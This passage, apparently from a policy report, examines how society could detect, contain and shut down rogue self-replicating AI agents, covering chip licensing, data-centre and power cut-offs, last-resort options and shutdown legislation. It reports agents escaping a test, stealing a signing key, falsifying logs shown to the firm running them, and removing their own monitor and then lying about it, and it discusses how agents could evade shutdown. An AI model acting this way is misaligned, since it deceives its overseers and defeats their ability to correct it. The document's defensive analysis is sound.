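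A common reply is that a population of agents could consist of many small groups, so that finding one would not reveal the rest. Police have found it very hard to eliminate some criminal and insurgent networks organised this way. But groups that share little cannot easily combine their work. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a method that finds one group may well find others.

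Critics also argue that governments could police paid computing power. A thief who wants to spend stolen money on thousands of advanced chips has to deal with sellers, landlords and cloud companies, which governments can regulate even if the crime itself is hard to stop. Defenders of METR's argument reply that business would move from countries that check carefully to countries that don't. Strict rules in the main markets could still make computing power scarcer and more expensive for rogue agents, which would slow their growth without stopping it.

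Defenders also benefit from the amount of hardware that large models need. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters (the numbers in the weights file) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At two bytes each, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 such chips, before counting working memory. Few people have that many chips to spare, and those who do usually know what is running on them.

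This protection is weakening as smaller models improve. Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single chip, did better in Palisade's test than its much larger relative and as well as GPT-5.4. Hardware still limits where the strongest models can run, but an agent that only has to survive may not need the strongest model.

Defenders will also usually have better models and far more chips to run them on. They can use both to find flaws before rogue agents do and to search logs for signs of the agents. This advantage varies between defenders. A large cloud company can use the newest model within days, whereas the owner of a neglected server may not install updates for years. Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with an open model, so during that analysis its model gave it no lead over an attacker using open weights.

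Most of these replies suggest that the authorities could keep the population of rogue agents small and poor, but not that they could shut it down. METR's argument is more convincing about whether rogue agents could survive than about whether their numbers could grow. The replies and METR's argument are both consistent with some rogue agents always running somewhere, but never enough to matter much.

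### Agents that can change suppliers

An agent can keep working after it loses access to a model. Its task, instructions and notes are ordinary files, and many commercial harnesses let a customer choose between models from different companies. If one supplier suspends the account, the harness may be able to continue with another supplier's model, in which case no single supplier can stop the agent.

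Several suppliers together might be able to cut off an agent's access to a model. Suppose five companies offer a good enough model, and each has a 90% chance of recognising and refusing a particular agent. If they act independently, the chance that all five refuse it is about 59%. Sharing reports would raise that figure, because the first company to identify the agent could tell the other four.

Even perfect cooperation has limits, because an agent can run an open-weight model on its own machine without anyone's permission. That model would be weaker than the best hosted ones, however, so the agent might no longer be able to earn enough to cover its costs or stay hidden. For now, this makes the companies that host the best models a useful point of control. They will become less useful as open models get good enough for the agent's purposes, even if the best models stay ahead.

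### Why removal may never finish

Even if every group of rogue agents dies out, new ones may keep appearing. Cadotte analyses this with the mathematics of populations. In a simple version, each unauthorised copy leaves m successors on average before somebody removes it, and s new copies arrive from outside in each generation. The number of copies then changes from U to

mU + s

If m is below one, the population settles at s/(1 − m), where s is the number of new arrivals per generation. With m at 0.8 and 10 arrivals per generation, it settles at 50 copies, even though every original group eventually disappears. Faster removal that lowers m to 0.5 reduces the population to 20, while halving the arrivals instead reduces it to 25. If arrivals keep growing, the population grows too, even if every group dies out.

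If a model's weights are open, new swarms appear when people launch agents and then lose control of them. Responders could shut down every swarm and still face just as many the next year, which is roughly the situation of companies that fight spam.

Removing agents can also change the mix of those that remain. In another of Cadotte's examples, one kind of agent has a 1% chance of making an unauthorised copy at each opportunity and another has a 51% chance. The riskier kind starts as 10% of the population but reproduces twice as fast. No individual agent becomes more dangerous, but by the eighth generation the riskier kind makes up 93% of the population, and the total number of unauthorised copies is 4.64 times what it would have been if both kinds had reproduced at the same rate.

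A defence that catches only careless agents could leave the careful ones to multiply, as a weak course of antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria. Agents can evolve this way only if they differ from one another and pass their differences on. Cadotte considers the timing of any such evolution uncertain, and the 2026 swarms, which OpenAI launched itself, are not examples of it.

### Extremely costly or impossible?

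Gruetzemacher adopts a definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which nobody controls the AI systems and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". If regaining control is extremely costly, responders need a plan for containing the system, neutralising it and recovering afterwards, but if it is impossible, such a plan won't help and only prevention is useful.

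Nobody can eradicate a model once its weights are published, but the weights do nothing until somebody runs them. Regaining control therefore means stopping the agents that are running and being able to stop later ones. This may be difficult but possible, or even easy.

Gruetzemacher sorts systems that resist control by how capable they are and how deeply they have established themselves.

| | Not yet established | Widely established |
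|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain | A replicating swarm, individually unsophisticated but hard to eradicate |
| Highly capable | A system that has just escaped and still depends on identifiable machines | A system that anticipates countermeasures and may control money or other assets |

Self-hosted agents of the kind METR described would start on the left and move right if they succeeded. A highly capable system is most vulnerable just after it gets out, when it still depends on a few machines that somebody could find, so a day's delay in responding at that stage may do more harm than a month's delay later.

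The possible responses fall into three classes: the mildest affects at most one facility, the next shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and the most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity. Gruetzemacher proposes using each class only when the incident does about as much damage as the response would. By that standard, a few hundred rogue agents committing fraud would never justify cutting off a region's internet, so society might tolerate them indefinitely even if it could remove them.

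The middle class also assumes that the agents depend on infrastructure the authorities can reach. Responders could test this during an incident by searching for the agents in two independent ways and comparing the results. If the first search finds a sites, the second finds b, and c sites appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is

ab/c

If the searches find 80 and 60 sites, with 48 in common, the estimate is 100 sites, of which responders have found 92. If only 12 were in common, the estimate would be 400, and they would have found 128. Finishing the job looks possible in the first case, though it would take a lot of work, while in the second most of the sites have yet to be found. The estimate will be too low if some sites are hard to find by either method, as the best-hidden ones probably are.

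Other observations would also shift the classification.

| What responders observe | Towards "extremely costly" | Towards "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| New sites after a cut-off | Fewer each week | As many as before, or more |
| Activity when they restore a small part of the network | None returns | It returns each time, from sources they can't trace |
| Control of the machines | People can still disconnect them physically | People can't reach them, or can't survive without what they run |

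No single row would settle whether a case belongs in the "impossible" class. It would belong there only if the agents kept operating after responders had tried every measure that society could survive, and responders had no prospect of better ones. It would leave that class if responders found and cut something all the agents relied on, such as a supplier or a group of sites, and activity then stayed down.

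It is hard to confirm that the agents have stayed down, because agents that have stopped and agents that are lying low look the same from outside. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. Responders could restore service one part at a time and watch each part before restoring the next, but every extra day of watching prolongs the harm to people still cut off.

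## Could chips, data centres or electricity serve as the off switch?

A self-hosted agent may be able to change its accounts, the websites it uses and even its model, but it always needs chips, and the chips need a building and electricity. Researchers and lawmakers have therefore looked for an off switch in the hardware. Today, data-centre operators can act fastest, shutting machines down within minutes of learning which ones to target. Chips that refuse to work without permission could eventually help against operators who don't cooperate. Cutting the power is a weaker option than it sounds, at least in the United States, because officials there have no quick and lawful way to order it.

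### A chip that needs permission to run

The best-known design is the operating licence in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security. It would work as follows:

1. Each AI chip for data centres contains a security module, a protected component that can block the rest of the chip.
2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence for that particular chip, which expires after a set time.
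3. The module checks that the licence is current and that the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, is valid and up to date.
4. If either check fails, the module stops the chip from operating.

The issuer stops a chip by not renewing its licence. This has an advantage over sending a stop command, which an agent or owner might block. If they block messages to a licensed chip, it cannot receive a renewal and its licence runs out.

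The length of the licence determines how fast the switch works. The figures below assume that licences expire at evenly spaced times and that each chip renews only at the last moment.

| Licence length | Average wait between the decision to refuse and the stop | Chips that stop if the issuer is offline for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | All of them |
| 1 day | 12 hours | About 4% |
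| 30 days | 15 days | About 0.1% |

Nitzberg's proposed keep-alive signal corresponds to the one-minute licence. It could stop a swarm almost at once, but an hour-long fault at the issuer would also halt every hospital and bank that relied on such chips. A 30-day licence would avoid that problem but would be nearly useless against anything as fast as the July attack. Chips could renew early to get through short outages, but a refusal to renew would then take longer to stop them.

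The issuer also has to know which chips to refuse. Its list of chips doesn't show what each one is running, and a cloud company may move a customer's work between chips during the day. Refusing licences for all of the company's chips would stop every customer's work. For an agent running on rented chips, suspending the account is faster and much more precise. Licences make more sense against an operator who self-hosts agents on their own chips and ignores requests to stop.

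### What exists, and what needs hardening

AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the features an off switch would need, and some companies already use hardware licences commercially. CNAS points out that the iPhone uses on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications, Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and some video games rely on a security chip to prevent cheating.

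The main gap is security, because commercial versions don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies the same open problem and includes national governments among the possible attackers. CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident first, so that any interference leaves permanent marks. That would be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Fully tamper-proof chips, which would make visits less necessary, could come later.

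CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years for the work. If they had started when the report came out in January 2024, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028.

The module may be easier to defend against runaway agents than against the smugglers CNAS mainly had in mind. A swarm that has taken over somebody else's machines can't open the case and physically tamper with the chip, so the module would only have to withstand software attacks. But the July agents were good at finding software flaws, and an operator who wants a swarm to keep running could do the physical tampering.

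### The chips already sold

A law can require security modules in new chips but can't add them to existing ones. CNAS suggests that firmware updates could add an early version of the licence to chips due for export to places where smuggling is likely. Updating chips that are already installed is harder because their owners have to accept the update, and the owners a government most wants to control have the most reason to refuse.

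Older chips provide a shrinking share of the world's computing power for AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that this computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If that rate continued and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide 10% of the total after two years and 1% after four, even if none of them wore out.

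Chip licensing would greatly help control the training of the largest models but would do less against a swarm, which needs far fewer chips. If there are ten million unlicensed chips when the law takes effect, they may provide only 1% of the world's computing power four years later, but there would still be up to ten million of them. The population of rogue agents that METR considered would need 10,000, or one in a thousand.

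The most advanced chips depend on suppliers in a few allied countries, so CNAS thinks only those countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in all new advanced chips. The scheme would not cover chips that China designs and makes for itself.

### Finding a chip by timing its answer

Before anyone can shut down a self-hosted swarm, they have to find it, and chips whose location can be verified would help. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the answer comes back after four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai can't answer a server in Virginia that quickly, whatever its owner does. Real connections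 are slower than light and take detours, so the method gives only a maximum distance, but measurements from more servers can narrow down the location. The method works only if the answer comes from the chip in question, which again depends on secure hardware.

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. As drafted, it would allow checks through facility inspections, company attestations of where their chips are, or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

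Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsored the bill, said in the interview that Nvidia's representatives had told him something different in private: "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about it. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral. Still, the two statements may be compatible, because any company can sign a statement about where its chips are, but it is much harder to provide signals that stay reliable when the owner is trying to deceive the server.

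The bill is now close to becoming law. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the measures the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for more than half a century.

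Even then, the government would have a better idea of where chips are but no new way to stop them. That could save days in the search for a self-hosted swarm on smuggled chips. It would not have helped in the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI already knew where its chips were.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that its chips do not have kill switches or back doors (hidden ways in) and should not have them. He argued mainly that building such a control into every chip would make them all less secure, because hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit it. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s that the US government designed to give itself access. Researchers found flaws in it. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this publicly. Chinese regulators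 had summoned the company days earlier to ask about supposed back doors in the chips it sold there, and foreign customers who think the US government can switch off their data centres have good reason to buy elsewhere.

CNAS had already replied to part of this in its 2024 report, arguing that the scheme needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. The owner of a licensed chip would know about the licence, and the issuer would not need to see what the chip was doing.

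That answers the fear of spying well, but it only partly answers Reber's argument. Someone who stole the issuer's licence-signing key could keep chips running after they had been refused licences, and someone who knocked the issuer offline could stop everybody else's chips. Both attacks are plausible, since the July agents stole a signing key from Hugging Face over a weekend.

Dividing the power to issue licences would reduce both risks. Suppose there are three issuers, and a chip needs valid signatures from any two. Suppose also that each issuer has a 1% chance of being offline at a given moment and a 1% chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year. Chips can't renew if at least two issuers are offline, and a thief can issue licences only with at least two keys. The chance of either is

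3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single issuer. The calculation assumes that the issuers fail independently. If all three ran the same software, one flaw could undo most of the benefit.

The design therefore addresses Nvidia's technical objection reasonably well, although nobody has tested it across the whole industry. It offers no technical solution for foreign customers who don't trust the issuers.

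### What has to be ready before a data-centre shutdown

Shutting down a rogue model that runs only in data centres is technically fairly simple, according to Barnett and colleagues at MIRI. Most of the difficulty is in first finding out where AI chips are and which ones the model is using. The researchers graded many measures by how ready the technology was in 2025. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means that real use would take significant effort, and "low" means that no working prototype exists or that important parts are still undefined.

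| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of chips through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Monitor or restrict computing at the level of the data centre | High |
| Decide which data centres need monitoring | Medium |
| Concentrate AI chips in a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
| Track location through features of the chip | Low |
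| Monitor or restrict computing through features of the chip | Low |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low |

The researchers call these grades preliminary. The low grades for chip features are compatible with CNAS's view that much of the technology is already in wide use, because making a phone that rejects unauthorised applications is much easier than making a chip that a hostile owner can't tamper with. The top rows are more useful because they show that governments could start recording shipments and visiting buildings without any new technology. Barnett and colleagues urge governments to begin tracking chips internationally soon, because every year of delay adds more chips to find.

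A register of chips doesn't show which chips a particular swarm is using. Barnett and colleagues give the example of tracing a model by its internet address, but the address may lead only to a sandbox, as it did on the DSE wiki. The search would then have to go from the sandbox provider to its customer, then to the company that supplies the model, and then to the data centre. If each of these four takes six hours to answer, the search takes a day. Agreeing in advance whom to call and what evidence will suffice could cut that to an hour or two, at almost no cost.

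Closing the right building may still not stop the model. Large suppliers run the same model at several sites and send each request to one with free capacity, so an agent's requests can move to another site when one closes. Axios similarly notes that the most capable systems run across many computers and have no single plug. If the model is rented, the supplier can instead block the agent's account at every site.

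Operators should also rehearse the shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on the political response, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. A rehearsal at a data centre would test practical details, such as whether anyone answers the emergency number at night, whether the list of machines is correct, and what breaks when the machines restart. Such a rehearsal might have helped OpenAI, which at first missed a running version of the July model's family. Operators could limit the cost by practising on one section of a building during planned maintenance.

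Barnett and colleagues are much less confident about shutting down a model that has spread across personal computers or a botnet. They say that finding all the copies could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", and that it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible. They suggest researching drastic measures, such as turning off parts of the electrical grid, and ways to prevent the spread, such as identity checks on cloud services. They hope that a system for monitoring AI chips could exempt home computers, unless very capable models are already widely available or need very little computing power.

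How soon that exception might apply depends on how quickly small models improve. Monitoring home computers would intrude on far more people than monitoring data centres does. Barnett and colleagues argue for acting early partly for this reason, because they expect that controlling dangerous models after they spread would take much more invasive measures. Critics can reply that even the early measures would give governments much control over computing, and that a few registered data centres would make convenient targets for attackers.

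### Cutting off the electricity

A utility can cut off a building's electricity from outside without understanding the AI model running inside. In October 2026, Colgan and colleagues asked when that would be useful and whether US officials could order it in time.

They think a power cut would be most wanted in what they call a middle-range scenario. If an AI system threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and if it were a minor nuisance, somebody could revoke its credentials. A middle-range system is moderately dangerous and runs on identifiable machines, but no developer can switch it off. Their example continues the case of the firm that adapts a licensed model and runs it on leased machines. Over several weeks, the firm's agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more credentials under the firm's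 own verified account, so no complete list of its access exists. It collects payments that it describes as consulting fees and shows the firm logs falsified so that nothing looks wrong.

Authorities would cut the power only after milder measures had failed. Colgan and colleagues list four possible reasons why they might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to, the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable hostile system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge, so responders should not count on at least one safeguard holding. If each had an independent 10% chance, all four would coincide once in 10,000 cases, but a shared cause would make this more likely.

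They then identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the machines might be impossible to find, the site might have backup power, or it might be unclear what the law says and which institutions would have to act.

Cutting off grid electricity may not stop a data centre, because data centres buy backup power to keep running without the grid. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their own supply almost at once, which left the grid with some 1,500 megawatts of unused electricity.

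Federal officials have come to rely on data centres' ability to run on backup power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on backup generators so that homes could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, an emergency order to prevent blackouts authorised a power distributor to move large customers to backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). The government can therefore take a data centre off the grid in some emergencies, but these orders are meant to save electricity while the computers keep working.

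Many data centres store enough generator fuel for a day or more and can have more delivered, and some generate their own power all the time. If the operator refuses to help, cutting grid power has no effect until the fuel runs out. A cooperative operator could turn off the generators, but could also turn off just the relevant machines, without affecting everyone else in the building.

The power cut also has to come before the agent sets itself up elsewhere. If, for example, finding the building took 2 hours, a court order took 24 and the generator fuel lasted another 24, the agent would have 50 hours to find other machines. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents may be able to move faster than any order, and that cutting the power would be unlikely to stop them.

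### Why American law offers no quick cut

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. The people who wrote those rules also did not imagine that something happening inside one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but the agent might copy itself in the meantime.

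The white paper nevertheless treats the courts as the realistic route if private companies won't act, and calls cutting power from the grid a weak backstop at best. It also finds that current policy proposals deal mostly with who should decide to stop a system, not how to carry out that decision. According to the German broadcaster DW, one bill that Representative Ted Lieu has promoted would have the AI company itself disable or slow down its systems. That doesn't help when the company has no control over the machines.

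These findings are a serious problem only where the data-centre operator won't cooperate, and most operators probably would. Few companies would want to defend in court a decision to keep hosting an attack on hospitals after officials had shown them the evidence. If an operator refuses, the internet connection may be a better target than the power supply. The internet providers that cut off McColo were private companies that chose to stop doing business with it. Cutting the connection doesn't stop the model, but it prevents the agent from reaching its victims or copying itself to other sites, and backup generators can't restore the connection. Disconnection works only if the responders find every connection, and Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to force it unsuitable, untested or both.

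### Last resorts against a model that is everywhere

Suppose all of this fails and copies of a dangerous system are running on computers around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, the RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take by itself at short notice. Vermeer considered only an AI that threatened humanity or the survival of the US government, which is far more serious than anything that happened in 2026.

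The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer found the effect highly uncertain. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and the buildings that house large computers may weaken it especially well. A rough estimate in the report is that it would take about 150 explosions to reach a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. The pulses could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack.

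Shutting down the internet worldwide would not involve bombs, but the internet has no central switch. It has more than 600 active or planned submarine cables and over a thousand places where networks exchange traffic, controlled by many companies and governments. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Temporarily disrupting the systems that direct traffic might be feasible with enough cooperation, but a capable AI might find ways round it.

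The shutdown would do enormous harm because banks, traffic control, emergency services and factories depend on the internet. If six billion users lost an average of $10 a day, the cost would be $60 billion a day, not counting deaths caused by ambulances failing to arrive. By the rule for judging a block, the shutdown would be worth it only if it prevented more than $60 billion of harm a day.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies could not easily spread or coordinate, but those with chips and power would keep running. People would then have to find and remove them without using the internet to organise the search.

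The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that spread themselves, some to use up the computing power the rogue system needs and others to find and delete it. This is in principle the most targeted of the three options, but Vermeer calls it speculative and warns that people might lose control of these programs too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing one matters most. Planning with other countries beforehand would also be safer than improvising alone. If responders can identify specific targets, Vermeer would prefer much less destructive steps, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region. According to Brown, however, the United States does not yet have a quick and lawful way to cut the power even to a group of data centres.

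In the cases responders are most likely to face, phoning the right operator is more effective than any of the drastic measures and harms far fewer people.

| Measure | Hosting case where it helps most | Speed | Preparation needed | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator shuts down identified machines | All three | Minutes, after the search | Chip records, contacts for tracing, rehearsals | Other users of those machines |
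| Issuer refuses to renew chip licences | Self-hosted | Minutes to weeks, depending on the length of the licence | Years of work on secure chips; trusted issuers | Everyone who uses the refused chips |
| Location checks on chips | Self-hosted | Stops nothing, but may shorten the search by days | Chips that can answer securely, or regular inspections | Low; some loss of privacy for owners |
| Providers disconnect a building from the internet | Self-hosted, with an uncooperative operator | Probably hours if providers agree | A list of the building's connections | Everyone with machines in the building |
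| Court orders a building's power cut | Self-hosted, with an uncooperative operator | Probably days, including backup fuel | Clear legal powers; a plan for the generators | Everyone with machines in the building |
| Authorities cut power to a region | Self-hosted, at many sites in one area | Hours to days, depending on backup power | Legal powers; protection for hospitals and water supplies | Everyone in the region |
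| Worldwide internet shutdown | Self-hosted, in many countries | Uncertain, and probably never complete | Agreement among many companies and governments | Severe and worldwide |
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions | Self-hosted, in many countries | Immediate where it works | Nuclear weapons; warnings that other nuclear powers believe | Catastrophic, with a risk of nuclear war |

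## Who may order a shutdown, and when?

An operator who ignores a phone call may obey a legal order, if some official has the power to give one. As of December 2026, few officials have that power. Since August, the European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model, though it probably couldn't do so quickly. The United States has no shutdown law written for AI and has improvised with export controls. Britain has rejected calls for a kill switch. Proposals in Congress and California would go further, but neither is law.

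### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it find and exploit security flaws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers because it could not reliably check their nationality. The department lifted the controls later that month.

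The order concerned foreigners but led to a worldwide shutdown. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power here but no coherent rules on when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic had little recourse because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the law that courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies.

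Export controls are a poor tool against a swarm like July's. They restrict who may have access to a model, so a company whose own American staff run the agents could continue without breaking an export control order.

The federal government also looks at some models before release, but only if companies agree. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to give officials access up to 30 days early to measure the models' hacking abilities, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In October the administration still had not published its framework for this access. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that this left it unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with other governments.

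### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would make the largest AI companies keep a working means of stopping their models, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an order would work as follows:

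1. The secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to act in proportion to the incident. That could mean suspending one account, cutting off all users, stopping inference or shutting the model down.
3. The company preserves the weights and activity records, tells users how the order affects them, and confirms that it has complied.
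4. Officials verify this, by inspection if necessary, and the secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company has 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Four kinds of event count as covered incidents. One is unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The other three require no harm. They are interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. In October, an agent at OpenAI removed its own monitor and then denied having done so. That would probably count as a covered incident. It seems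 a minor matter for a cabinet secretary to handle, although a proportionate order might only end the session.

A model is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. If those prices halved, a model that had cost $150 million would no longer be covered, unless the department corrected this in its yearly update. A company is covered if it runs such a model, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This could include a cloud company that resells somebody else's model, but would not include a package store, the owner of a wiki or a business that only rents out sandboxes.

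It is unclear how the bill would treat open weights. A covered company must be able to stop inference of its model, but it cannot stop copies running on other people's machines. On a strict reading, no large commercial developer could publish the weights of a covered model. On a looser reading, the company would need to control only the copies it runs itself, and the requirement would not cover self-hosted copies. When the department updates the definitions, it would have to consider how developers release weights, so officials might decide a question that Congress left open.

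The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, and the order would presumably set its own timetable. The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to the steps that follow an order, such as notifying users. A company would have 15 days to report an incident. If OpenAI had been required to report the 27 June alert and had taken the full 15 days, the department would have learned of it on 12 July, a day after agents first extracted Hugging Face's internal data.

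Under the bill, a company could be fined $20 million a day for defying an order, and $2 million for other violations. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it might find even the larger fine bearable, though the government could also sue. Companies would have 30 days to correct a technical defect before it counted as a violation, so a company whose shutdown switch failed in an emergency might pay no fine. The bill does not require anyone to rehearse using the switch.

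In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, a member would have to reintroduce it. The detailed rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law.

Members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 15 September and an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). The first bill would have the national standards institute write guidelines for controlling agents.

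### Would it have covered the July attack?

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the bill addresses the problems caused by the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill counts events as covered incidents only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July agents were taking a test. Most of them also ran on a model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone.

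A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents on another company's servers have left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence. Some exclusion makes sense, because without one, every successful test designed to provoke bad behaviour would count as a federal incident. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it once a test affects anyone else's systems.

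The bill would also do little for site owners. It would exempt companies' confidential reports from public-records laws, and it would require notice only to a model's operators and users, not to the people the model has harmed. Under these rules, the moderator of DSE wiki would not have been notified or had access to the reports.

### California's plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours for the most urgent cases, according to the National Law Review. A California State Assembly committee noted that a 2025 draft of the act would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but not to have that ability. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required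 developers to be able to shut down a model.

Newsom has since accepted part of that idea. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The published list of proposals doesn't define an emergency, name the official who would decide or provide for an appeal.

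The plan goes further than Lieu's bill in one respect, by calling for independent testing and verification during training and development as well as after release. It could therefore bring in an outsider before release, when the July agents got loose.

The recommendations have no legal force yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). As introduced, a bipartisan bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown orders aren't on that list, so California might still be able to order shutdowns but lose the reports it would use to decide when to order one. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a version on 19 November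 that would leave stricter state laws in place, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no text by the end of the month.

### Britain and the European Union

In September, Hale (2026) revealed that the UK government had rejected a kill switch. The article's headline, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from a quotation that continues "created in the US". This points to a difficulty, since a British switch could not reach a model that an American company runs in America.

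Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. In principle, ministers could use these to order a British data centre to disconnect a machine or a British website to close. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so using it against a few hundred agents would be a bold step.

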